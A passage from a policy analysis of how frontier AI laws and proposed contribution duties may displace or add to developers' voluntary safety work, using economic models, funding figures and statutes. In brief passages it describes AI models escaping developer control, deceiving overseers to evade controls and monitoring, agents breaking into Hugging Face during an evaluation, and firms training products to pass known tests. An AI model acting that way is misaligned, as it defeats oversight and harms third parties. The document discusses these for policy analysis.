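The last row is best for the two firms together. Each invests twice as much as it would without a law, and each earns a third more. They can't reach this result with a simple promise, because once the developer has added 0.5, the specialist could raise its own profit to 0.313 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earned originally, so a developer that foresees this won't invest the extra amount. The two floors commit both firms, which gives both a reason to ask for the law.

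Even then, neither firm exceeds its legal minimum. Safety improves only because the minimums are higher than what the firms were doing before. Laufer and colleagues found firms exceeding the minimum only in a larger version of the model, in which firms also invest in performance. If work on safety makes performance cheaper to improve, and vice versa, both firms may do more than the law requires. But if only the specialist has a legal minimum, the developer in their simulations invests only in performance and leaves safety to the specialist.

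Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs like those in the example, some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms receive a share of revenue. The range of harmful floors is narrower if the developer's share is small. When that share is fixed at 20 percent, the range is only 0.45 to 0.50, because the developer was contributing little safety that it could withdraw.

The problem resembles an older one in accident law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exposes only some of them to its cost encourages the others to invest too little in prevention. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

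### A second model, in which weak floors do no harm

In Tsoy's model of one provider and several competing product companies, a floor never reduces safety investment. The product companies bear the cost of accidents, so each wants its product to reach a certain level of safety even without a law.

Suppose each company wants 10 units of safety. If the provider supplies 4, each company adds 6. A floor of 8 on the finished products changes nothing, because the products already exceed it. If the provider tried to exploit the floor by supplying nothing, each company would add 10. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, the specialist makes up for the developer's withdrawal only if the law forces it to.

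The provider would also lose money by withdrawing. The companies negotiate its fee after they know how much safety it has supplied, and a company that has to add 10 units itself will pay less for access than one that has to add only 6. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the firms agree on revenue shares before either invests, so the specialist can't respond to a less safe model by asking for better terms. Tsoy attributes the different results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation is probably an important reason for the difference.

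Either assumption could fit an AI company. A provider that sells access at prices it can change at any time is closer to Tsoy's model, because customers can compare its safety with its price. A long partnership with a fixed share of revenue is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model. The backfiring effect may therefore arise under particular contracts and weak floors, but legislators shouldn't treat it as a general prediction.

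A different problem arises in Tsoy's model when the duty falls on the provider. If a law raises the provider's contribution from 4 units to 7, each company cuts its own from 6 to 3, and the products are as safe as before. The provider has to supply more than 10 units before total safety rises. This is complete crowding out, even though the companies that cut back are not under the duty. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a floor of 0.5 on the developer alone raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.75, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does.

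The companies' cuts may be efficient, because the provider's work protects every company's product. If the provider does 3 more units of work, ten companies could each do 3 fewer. The duty might then make the same level of safety cheaper and free people for other work. But a regulator who looked only at the provider would report a large improvement in safety even though customers were no safer.

Tsoy also considered who should be liable for accidents. If a law divides existing liability between the provider and its customers, investment doesn't change, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. The principle from accident law, which this seems to contradict, matters most when the parties can't easily bargain. A victim outside the supply chain, for example, has no fee to renegotiate. If the law adds new liability, safety investment may rise because accidents cost more, or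 fall because the business becomes less profitable.

### Where the models agree

In both models, a floor raises safety if it is higher than the level firms would have chosen anyway, the regulator enforces it, and the firms stay in the market. The risk of backfiring therefore comes from low floors, as it did in the experiments with students. Both models also imply that the firm named in the law may not be the one that pays for it. In the earlier table, a strong floor on the specialist alone can bring safety to 1 but leaves the specialist with no profit. A real specialist in that position would probably leave the market.

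Neither model includes frontier developers racing each other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models such a race, in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The model concerns the price of compute, but a levy on each unit would have the same effect as a higher price. When the developers are identical, a higher price raises safety only if better performance makes systems sufficiently harder to keep safe.

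For example, suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of their compute, and the compute for each falls by 10 percent. If a 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by 1.5 percent, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 3 percent. If it lowers safety by only 0.5 percent, the odds fall by about 3 percent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for frontier AI, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

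Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a developer only slightly more concerned about safety than its rival can make a disaster more likely. A duty that burdens one rival more than another could affect the race in a similar way, though they didn't model such a duty.

These results are theoretical, and no study has yet tested them on AI supply chains. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks and covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. It is therefore less useful for the dangers that most concern legislators writing frontier AI laws.

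Both supply-chain models also assume that the regulator can measure safety itself. In practice, a regulator might have to rely on scores from a known set of tests. A specialist could then meet a floor of 1 by training its product to pass those tests, while neglecting dangers they don't cover. The two floors that worked well in Laufer and colleagues' model would still commit both firms to investing more, but part of that investment would go toward better test scores.

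## What AI developers contribute and what laws now require

How much voluntary work a duty can displace depends on how much developers do already. Several frontier developers pay for outside research, write guidance together and warn one another about threats. The EU and three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, but they mostly govern how a developer manages its own models. The laws require very little that other developers could use.

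### Money for outside research

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research (*AI Safety Fund*). The money came from those four companies and from philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. In December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 organisations, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on monitoring AI agents for hidden scheming and on testing models for biological and cyber risks.

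The Forum doesn't say how much each company gave. If the four founding companies had split a $10 million fund equally, with no other donors, each would have paid $2.5 million, or about $0.8 million a year over three years. New York and Illinois call a developer large if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Even for a company just above that threshold, $0.8 million would be less than 0.2 percent of revenue, and the four founders are far bigger. This estimate excludes their own safety research, which probably costs them much more.

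The companies seem to have given to the fund only once. The Forum reports the fund's size as over $10 million both at its start in 2023 and now, and it plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, but it names neither as a donor. They may be free riding, although Amazon has supported safety research elsewhere.

One example is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, philanthropists and several public agencies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money.

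Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that backs the project. The size of this contribution is hard to measure, because the credits may be worth their face value to researchers who would otherwise buy computing time, but they probably cost Amazon less than that if it has idle computers.

OpenAI joined a fund that a government and some of its rivals were already funding. It would have had less reason to give if it had treated their money as a substitute for its own. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying that safe AI "cannot be achieved by any single organisation". A conditional cooperator might say this, but so might a company that wanted to be seen alongside its rivals. OpenAI may also have moved the money from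 grants it would have made on its own, in which case total funding rose by less than its £5.6 million contribution.

The project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Some good proposals probably went unfunded, even if most of the rejected ones were weak. The UK AI Security Institute said in February that it would open another round in the summer, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. Other academic grants are still planned.

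### Guidance, tools and warnings

Developers also contribute staff time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports that anyone can read, on subjects such as red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), capability tests and security.

| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 |
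| 2026, to the end of July | 6 | 1 |

The eight documents from 2025 all came out before California passed its frontier AI law that September, and the seven from 2026 came out after the law took effect in January. These counts give no sign that members stopped writing guidance once they had a legal duty to meet, but they don't measure how many hours members gave or how good the guidance was.

Two of the 2026 documents address requirements of the new laws. One covers cyber risks in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and the other covers incident reporting. The laws may have made this guidance more useful to members, much as the pipeline inspection rules created demand for shared tools. Another brief covers adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Preventing this protects members'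 products as well as the public.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have also built a common method for rating how serious it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards against cyber misuse. When the Forum published the method, Amazon said it had contributed, and Anthropic thanked security experts across the member companies. A developer that uses the method doesn't have to invent its own, and its ratings are more useful to others because they share a scale.

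Warnings about specific threats reach fewer people. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), security flaws and improved safety procedures. It gave no figures for how much they had exchanged or who had supplied it, so one member could be sending most of the warnings while the others only read them.

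The shared information is a club good because only signatories receive it. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. Wider access would protect more models but remove one reason to join.

Some companies publish accounts of how people have misused their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a sheet of evidence for grading AI companies, lists seven such reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and June 2025. The institute's later sheet, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), lists two from Anthropic, published in March and August 2025. Rivals and the public can learn from these reports. The reports also show customers that the company is watching for abuse, which gives it a commercial reason to write them.

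### Three state laws with one template

Illinois was the third state to adopt a frontier AI law with the same core requirements, after California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

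| Rule | Takes effect | Conduct duty | Participation duty | Compulsory payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Test the riskiest models, reduce their risks and secure them | Report serious incidents | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and implement a safety framework | Report critical incidents | None |
| California SB 813 | January 2027 | None | None | None |
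| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Report critical incidents | Share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | As in SB 53, plus a yearly audit | Report critical incidents | Share of the regulator's costs |

None of these laws requires developers to fund safety research, build tools for others or help write standards. New York and Illinois come closest, because they require large developers to pay for the offices that administer the laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the direct and indirect costs among developers pro rata.

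Part of the fee pays for a shared safety good, a yearly report that New York's office must produce from 2028. The report must include anonymised information about incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. But the fee covers only administration, so the office would find it hard to use the money for research grants.

The fee could still be large compared with voluntary giving. If an office cost $6 million a year and six developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $1 million, more than the $0.8 million a year that each founder might have given to the AI Safety Fund. These figures are illustrative. A regulator is a poor substitute for research, so paying the fee gives developers little reason to cut research funding.

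Illinois also keeps its penalty from being a cheap alternative to paying the fee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the state can require a developer that hasn't paid its fee to pay it in full, on top of any other penalty. It can also charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file the required disclosure statement.

California's SB 53 creates a consortium to design a framework for a public cloud service, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) instead describes the law as setting up the service itself, called CalCompute, for startups and researchers. If the state builds CalCompute, public computing time might displace some of the credits that companies now donate. It might also make company grants more useful, because researchers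 with access to computing time can do more with the money.

### What developers must report

Incident reporting is the main participation duty. Developers in New York and Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

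New York's act defines a reportable incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and harm counts as catastrophic only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or the damage exceeds $1 billion. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, breaks into another company's computers and does $10 million of damage without hurting anyone. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

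Near misses like this are often the most useful incidents for other developers, because they reveal a weakness before anyone dies. Sharing many of them is legally voluntary, so a developer can comply with the law while adding very little to shared safety knowledge.

Other developers will also learn little from the reports that the law does require. New York and Illinois both exempt these reports from public records laws. Illinois's first yearly summary of them is due by January 2029, and regulators in both states must leave out of their summaries anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Regulators might disclose that two models had evaded monitoring without explaining how, which a rival would need to know to fix its own system.

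Compulsory reporting could still affect what developers share by choice. A company that has to recognise incidents within 72 hours needs people to look for them, and those people will also find problems worth mentioning to other companies. But its lawyers may worry that a warning sent to a rival will later prove that the company already knew enough to report. A May 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes informal information sharing from formal incident reporting. That distinction may reassure companies, though it wouldn't bind a regulator.

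EU law follows a similar pattern. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to test the models, reduce risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the authorities. These are mainly conduct duties, but incident reporting is a participation duty. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

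### Frameworks and audits

The three state laws build on an existing practice. The RAISE Act states that major developers had made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The legal minimum was therefore close to what the leading developers already did, and the largest change should come from developers that published little or nothing.

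New York's and California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The frameworks must explain how a developer handles ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models internally. They must also explain how the developer incorporates standards and industry best practices. This requirement makes a common standard more valuable to each developer, because it can cite the standard instead of defending its own method, but it doesn't oblige any developer to help write one.

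Illinois goes further by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the US, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, scheduled the audits to begin in 2028. It would require the developer to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days, and the report to explain the audit's methods.

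The audit duty concerns a company's own conduct, but part of what the audit produces is shared. Another auditor could copy a good method from the report, and another developer could use the report to prepare for its own audit. However, the audit checks whether a developer complies with the law and follows its own framework, not whether that framework is strict enough, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

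Under the Illinois bill, developers are also "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed best practice in what they disclose. The enacted law uses the same words about reporting incidents in less advanced models. In the experiments with students, stated expectations had some effect even without enforcement. One sentence in a statute is unlikely to change a large company's behavior much, but it does make clear that the legal minimum is not meant as a target.

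California has taken a voluntary approach to auditing. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, directs a state agency to develop criteria and designate independent verification organisations to assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text published by GovBuddy. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Another law signed on the same day created a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

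SB 813 makes the agency convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The duty falls on the state, so a company can decline to send anyone. Companies may take part anyway, because the groups will help decide what counts as a competent audit and an absent company will have no say. An audit that follows one of the resulting standards would also be relevant evidence if someone sued the developer, although it wouldn't decide the outcome by itself.

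The two states' laws may support each other. Illinois will make large developers buy audits, and California will help identify who is qualified to do them. The organisations California designates must also give the state yearly summaries of their standards and methods. If Illinois developers hire these organisations, Illinois's compulsory audits would pay for expertise that California's voluntary scheme helps to spread. However, the Illinois bill does not require developers to choose a California-approved auditor.

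In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it imposes no duty. It could still influence behaviour if companies treat it as a reference point, or if they hope to persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary.

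### Promises that become enforceable

Under the state laws, a framework is a public promise that the government can enforce, although the company chooses most of the details. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework will risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

This gives developers a reason to promise less, as participants did in the experiment modelled on the Paris climate agreement. Under New York's act, a developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Because dropping a promise would be conspicuous, a cautious lawyer might advise the company against making one.

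Anthropic's earlier policy said it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026, soon after SB 53 did, no longer committed it to pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. SB 53 already required large developers to implement the frameworks they published, according to AGORA's summary of the law, *California SB 53* (2025).

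The timing fits the idea that companies weaken promises once they become enforceable, but the small penalties are evidence against it. If Anthropic had expected a one in ten chance of breaking its pledge, the expected cost of a $1 million penalty would have been $100,000. Pausing the development of a frontier model could cost many times that in lost sales. The reported condition about competitors also suggests that competition was the main reason for the change. The law could still have played some part, because a court case might have hurt Anthropic's reputation more than its finances.

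According to Anthropic, the same revision also built the policy around published roadmaps and risk reports. Other developers can learn from a published risk report, whereas a pause would mainly have affected Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic may therefore have reduced one kind of commitment and increased another, and a single measure of voluntary effort would miss one of these changes.

### Measures of disclosure over time

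AI companies had a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments before these laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. The companies averaged a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some may have had good security that they didn't make public.

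Developers averaged 37 points out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to run. No law then required most of the information the index covers. The average fell to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), after the EU's duties had begun to apply.

The lower average score in the 2025 edition does not show that the EU law made companies more secretive, because that edition changed many questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding three companies that score 20 to five that score 60 lowers the average from 60 to 45, even if none of the original five has become less open. A fairer test would compare the same companies on the same questions across editions.

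In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, by contrast, OpenAI's grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C+ a year later, Anthropic's from C to C+, and Meta's from F to D−. All of these grades date from before SB 53 took effect, so companies can improve, or at least appear to, without a state law in force. The companies may have been preparing for the law, but they may also have been responding to the grades.

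Companies' frameworks could provide better evidence than overall scores. A researcher could count the specific, testable promises in the last framework each company published before its first legal duty and in the first one it published afterwards. The weakest frameworks should gain promises if the laws mainly raise minimum standards, while the strongest should lose some if the laws also discourage companies from exceeding them. Length would be a poor measure, because a company can write at length about all ten legal subjects without promising much.

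### Competition, incidents and law

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. This looks like conditional cooperation, since Anthropic's closest rival followed its lead within days.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The break-in gave OpenAI good reason to show that it would accept closer scrutiny, whatever Anthropic did. Illinois passed its audit law the same month, and California's governor signed SB 813 three days before Amodei's announcement. A company that expects to need auditors by 2028 gives up less by inviting evaluators in 2026.

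The pledge is also only a promise so far. If both companies carry it out, it would add the work evaluators do before Illinois's required audits start, plus anything they do beyond those audits afterward. The contribution would be larger if the evaluators published methods that other developers could use than if everything they learned stayed inside the companies.

Competition can weaken or strengthen developers' safety commitments. It seems to have weakened Anthropic's pause pledge in February, when pausing alone would have helped its rivals. In September, a competitor's promise may have strengthened OpenAI's own, because refusing would have made the company look less careful. Counting only one of these cases would lead to the wrong conclusion about how competition affects safety effort.

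Companies also influence the laws that bind them. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of SB 315, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. They may have supported it because they already did much of what it required. If so, their good disclosure was part of the reason for the law, and a researcher who compared them with other companies might mistakenly credit the law for it.

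India's spending rule was easier to study because researchers could compare many firms on either side of a threshold. Only a few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the level above which the state laws apply, and most of them operate in all three states and the EU. The $500 million revenue line separates large developers from smaller ones, but there may be hardly any companies just below it. The smaller developers must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, so they are not an untreated comparison group.

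The dates the laws take effect also do little to help isolate their effect on voluntary contributions. Companies knew what New York and Illinois would require months before January 2027 and could adjust early. Anything else that happens in 2027, such as another serious incident, will affect all of them at once. The required transparency reports cover model risks and tests, but they leave out the most useful figures, which are how much a developer spends on shared safety research and how much of that research it publishes.

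## Designing contribution duties for AI developers

No existing frontier AI law requires developers to pay for shared safety research, so a legislature that wanted such a duty would have to design it. The design would determine how much safety work developers still did voluntarily. A 4 percent charge, for example, could raise or lower total contributions, depending on whether developers had to pay it into a common fund or could count research they already do toward it.

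### Which developers to cover

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal for compulsory federal testing would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending threshold would suit a contribution duty because it covers a company that spends heavily on research before it sells much.

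Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that any cutoff gives companies a reason to restructure or stay just below it. If a 4 percent duty starts at a research budget of $500 million and applies to the whole budget, a company whose budget grows to $510 million suddenly owes $20.4 million. If the duty applies only to spending above $500 million, the company owes $0.4 million and has little reason to stay below the cutoff.

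The amount owed under a percentage duty shrinks with a company's budget, but the cost of proving compliance may not. A developer with a $10 million research budget would owe $400,000 under a 4 percent duty, and a $200,000 audit would raise its cost by half. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier on small firms than most AI rules are, because every firm already has procedures for paying them. If the law covers small developers at all, they could pay a simple charge while large ones account for their own research.

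A duty that depends on where a company works may also drive it away. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), a proposed ballot initiative, would cover companies that meet at least two of six size tests, which makes it hard to escape by holding down one figure. But a company must also either do most of its frontier research in California or have at least 100 people there working on frontier AI. A company that does most of its frontier research elsewhere and has 110 such staff in California could avoid the law by moving 11 of them out of the state. A duty on every company that sells in a country, calculated from its worldwide research, would be harder to avoid. A national government is better placed than a state to impose one, because few developers could afford to give up the whole US market.

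### Money, computing power, staff or results

Spending is easy to audit, but Brazil's research rules suggest that such audits reveal little about what the money achieved. Computing power can also be measured. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government require frontier companies to use a minimum share of their compute for published safety research or donate that share to safety nonprofits. The minimum might start at about 5 percent and later rise to 25 percent.

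When a law requires developers to devote a percentage of their compute to safety research, the total it applies to matters as much as the percentage. In Gan's illustrative lab, capability research uses 50 percent of all compute and safety research uses 5 percent. Requiring one-third of research compute to go to safety would give safety about 18 percent of all compute. A minimum of 25 percent of all compute would demand more, even though 25 percent is less than one-third.

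The lab could meet the one-third rule without doing any more safety research by cutting capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 10 percent and using the freed compute to serve customers. Few labs would want to do that, but reclassifying capability research as product development would have the same effect on the ratio. A rule that required a share of all compute would be harder to evade this way.

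Compute is a poor measure of work that needs few chips, such as drafting standards or investigating an incident. A company could also meet its quota by running huge experiments from which nobody learns anything. Staff hours are a better measure of standards work, though a company can send its least useful people.

Paying for results avoids some of these problems. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) suggests that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that meets a set standard. A fund might offer $50 million for a method that detects deception in models its inventors have never seen. Developers could still choose not to take part. This approach also works only if the fund can describe success in advance, so it suits evaluation tools better than open-ended research.

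### How high to set the floor

Suppose five developers of equal size spend 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 of every 100 units of their research spending on shared safety research. If a floor of 4 is introduced and the lowest two rise only to that level, they add 3 units between them. The other three already spend a combined 13 units above the floor, so the total falls below the original 30 if they cut more than 3 of those 13 units, or about 23 percent.

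A floor of 8 units per developer adds 14 units in total from developers who were contributing less. Only the most generous developer contributes more than the floor, by 4 units. Even if that developer cuts back to 8, total contributions rise by 10 units, to 40.

| Floor | Gaps filled | Already above the floor | Total if nobody withdraws | Total if all the excess goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 33 | 20 |
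| 6 | 8 | 8 | 38 | 30 |
| 8 | 14 | 4 | 44 | 40 |

The dividing line is 6, the average of what the five already give.

India's high spenders cut their social spending by about 30 percent relative to similar spenders not covered by the rule. If the top three developers here also cut their spending by 30 percent, but not below a floor of 4, they would spend 4, 5.6 and 8.4 units, and the total would fall from 30 to 26. With a floor of 8 and the same behaviour, the total would rise to 40.4. A legislature therefore needs to know how contributions are spread among developers as well as their average.

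The law could require larger developers to contribute a higher percentage than smaller ones. Keser and colleagues found that rich and poor group members mostly gave similar shares of what they had left after the required minimum, whatever that minimum was. If companies behaved this way, moving part of the required amount from small developers to large ones would raise the large developers' total contributions without lowering the share of the remainder they gave voluntarily.

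The timing is harder to settle. The AI Futures Project would start with a low requirement so auditors can learn which rules work. In Gan's model, safety research is worth most early in the period when AI speeds up its own development, because knowledge gained then reduces every later risk. A pilot before that period would fit both ideas, and the AI Futures Project recommends one now, at 5 to 20 percent. Another option is to raise the requirement only when danger rises. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, proposes setting risk thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging companies that cross them to move resources to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

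### Own research or a common fund

Developers get no credit under a levy for research they already do, as they would under a spending rule. If each of the five developers pays 4 units into a common fund, the fund receives 20. If each then cuts its own research by 4 units, or to zero if it was spending less than 4, their combined research falls from 30 to 13, and the total including the fund is 33. If nobody cuts back, the total is 50.

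The fund therefore does as well when payments displace research one for one as a 4-unit spending rule does when nobody withdraws anything. The comparison favours the fund because the fund requires more money. The developer that already spends 12 would pay 16 in total if it kept its own programme, and might reasonably complain that the law charges it as much as the developer that spends 2. A fund also has running costs, and its grantees may not have access to the newest models.

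A split duty could keep some of the benefits of both in-house research and a shared fund. Developers might spend half of the required amount on their own research, for which they have the models and expertise, and pay the rest into a fund for work that no company would choose. The fund could pay for work on problems that arise between companies, as the gas institute did with corroding furnaces.

Whoever chooses the projects will face pressure from the companies that pay. Oldham's initiative would bar from its proposed state commission anyone who, in the previous three years, held a senior job at a frontier company or received more than $100,000 from such companies in a single year. Commissioners could not work for a frontier company for five years after leaving. Such rules make capture less likely but also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. A research fund could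 let company researchers suggest topics and explain technical details, but leave the decisions to reviewers with no stake in the result.

Letting developers donate compute directly to nonprofits is simpler than pooling it, but a nonprofit that depends on one lab's compute may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about that lab's models. A common pool would weaken that dependence.

### What counts as safety work

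The AI Futures Project would have auditors check that companies publish the work, so that regulators could avoid most judgements about whether a project is safety or capability research. Suppose an experiment costs $5 million in compute and would produce a capability improvement worth $10 million to a company that kept it secret, but only $2 million if every rival learned of it. The company would run the experiment privately but would not spend its allocation for published safety research on it.

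Publication also turns the required research into a shared good, but companies may avoid using their best models and newest methods in research they must publish, which would make it less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors to approve other redactions case by case. Tests for biological or cyber weapons need similar protection because a detailed test can guide an attacker.

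Some safety work would still advance capability. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability directly. Gan's simulations suggest that such spillovers matter a good deal. In the cases Gan tested, committing to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works had little downside unless safety work also advanced capability.

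The publication rule doesn't ensure additionality, because a lab that already publishes interpretability research could count all of it. It doesn't ensure quality either, although outsiders can at least see a worthless paper and criticise it. The group's alternative is to let work stay private while auditors confirm its purpose and estimate how much it helps the company's own models. That would protect secrets better but bring back the judgements that the publication rule was meant to avoid.

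### Credit for giving more than the floor

A badly designed reward for generosity can cancel the duty's effect. Suppose the law lets developers sell any contribution above a floor of 4 units to those below it. The lowest two developers need 3 units and the others have 13 to sell, so everyone can comply without any new research and the total stays at 30. Letting developers carry their excess forward has a similar weakness, because one that gives 12 units this year could use the extra 8 to meet its duty for the next two years.

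Matching works better. Suppose the developers face a floor of 4 and the government adds half a unit for every unit they give above it. If developers don't change their voluntary giving, the government adds 6.5 units and the total is 39.5. The total falls below 30 only if they cut their voluntary giving by more than about 49 percent, compared with 23 percent without matching.

The match makes research cheaper, so developers might give more, or they might let the government take over part of the cost. If the top three cut their own giving until their research plus the match equals what they funded before, they withdraw a third of their excess. Total research is then 33 units, but the developers' own contributions have fallen from 30 to 28.7. A match funded by a levy on the same developers could also displace some of their giving.

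Regulators can recognize contributions without using money. Oldham's initiative would let companies with certified best practices expand a model's capabilities after 14 days' notice. Others would have to give 45 days' notice and could face a delay of up to 180 days. A contribution duty could offer similar priority to developers that share useful research, but a regulator should never approve a dangerous model faster because its developer contributed a lot. A published rating or faster access to public computing would carry less risk.

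### A third of research budgets

In 2023, Bengio and colleagues called for reserving a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They also argue that making models larger won't by itself solve problems such as dishonest answers and hidden goals, so companies without solutions must either release unsafe systems or fall behind less careful rivals.

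Their call was not a draft law, and their paper gives no rule for deciding what counts. Since then, policy has mostly taken a different approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for rules on common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Becker's proposed percentage is closer to the original idea.

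A sudden one-third rule would require the five developers in the example to raise their combined contribution from 30 units to about 167, and they couldn't find more than five times as many good safety researchers in a year. Much of the money would go to higher salaries, unused compute or relabelled projects. Labs might also hire researchers from universities and nonprofits, which would move safety work without increasing it. Raising the requirement over several years would give people time to train. The argument for a large increase may still be right, since a shortage of researchers limits how fast contributions can grow more than how large they can eventually become.

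### Tax credits

Axios (2025) reported that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began asking Republicans in March 2025 to include a safety tax credit in a budget bill. Haykel explains in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that developers could claim 25 percent of their spending on eight kinds of research if they published the findings, maintained a public safety framework and spent more than they had the year before. He argues that a credit would bring a developer's private reward for safety research closer to the public benefit.

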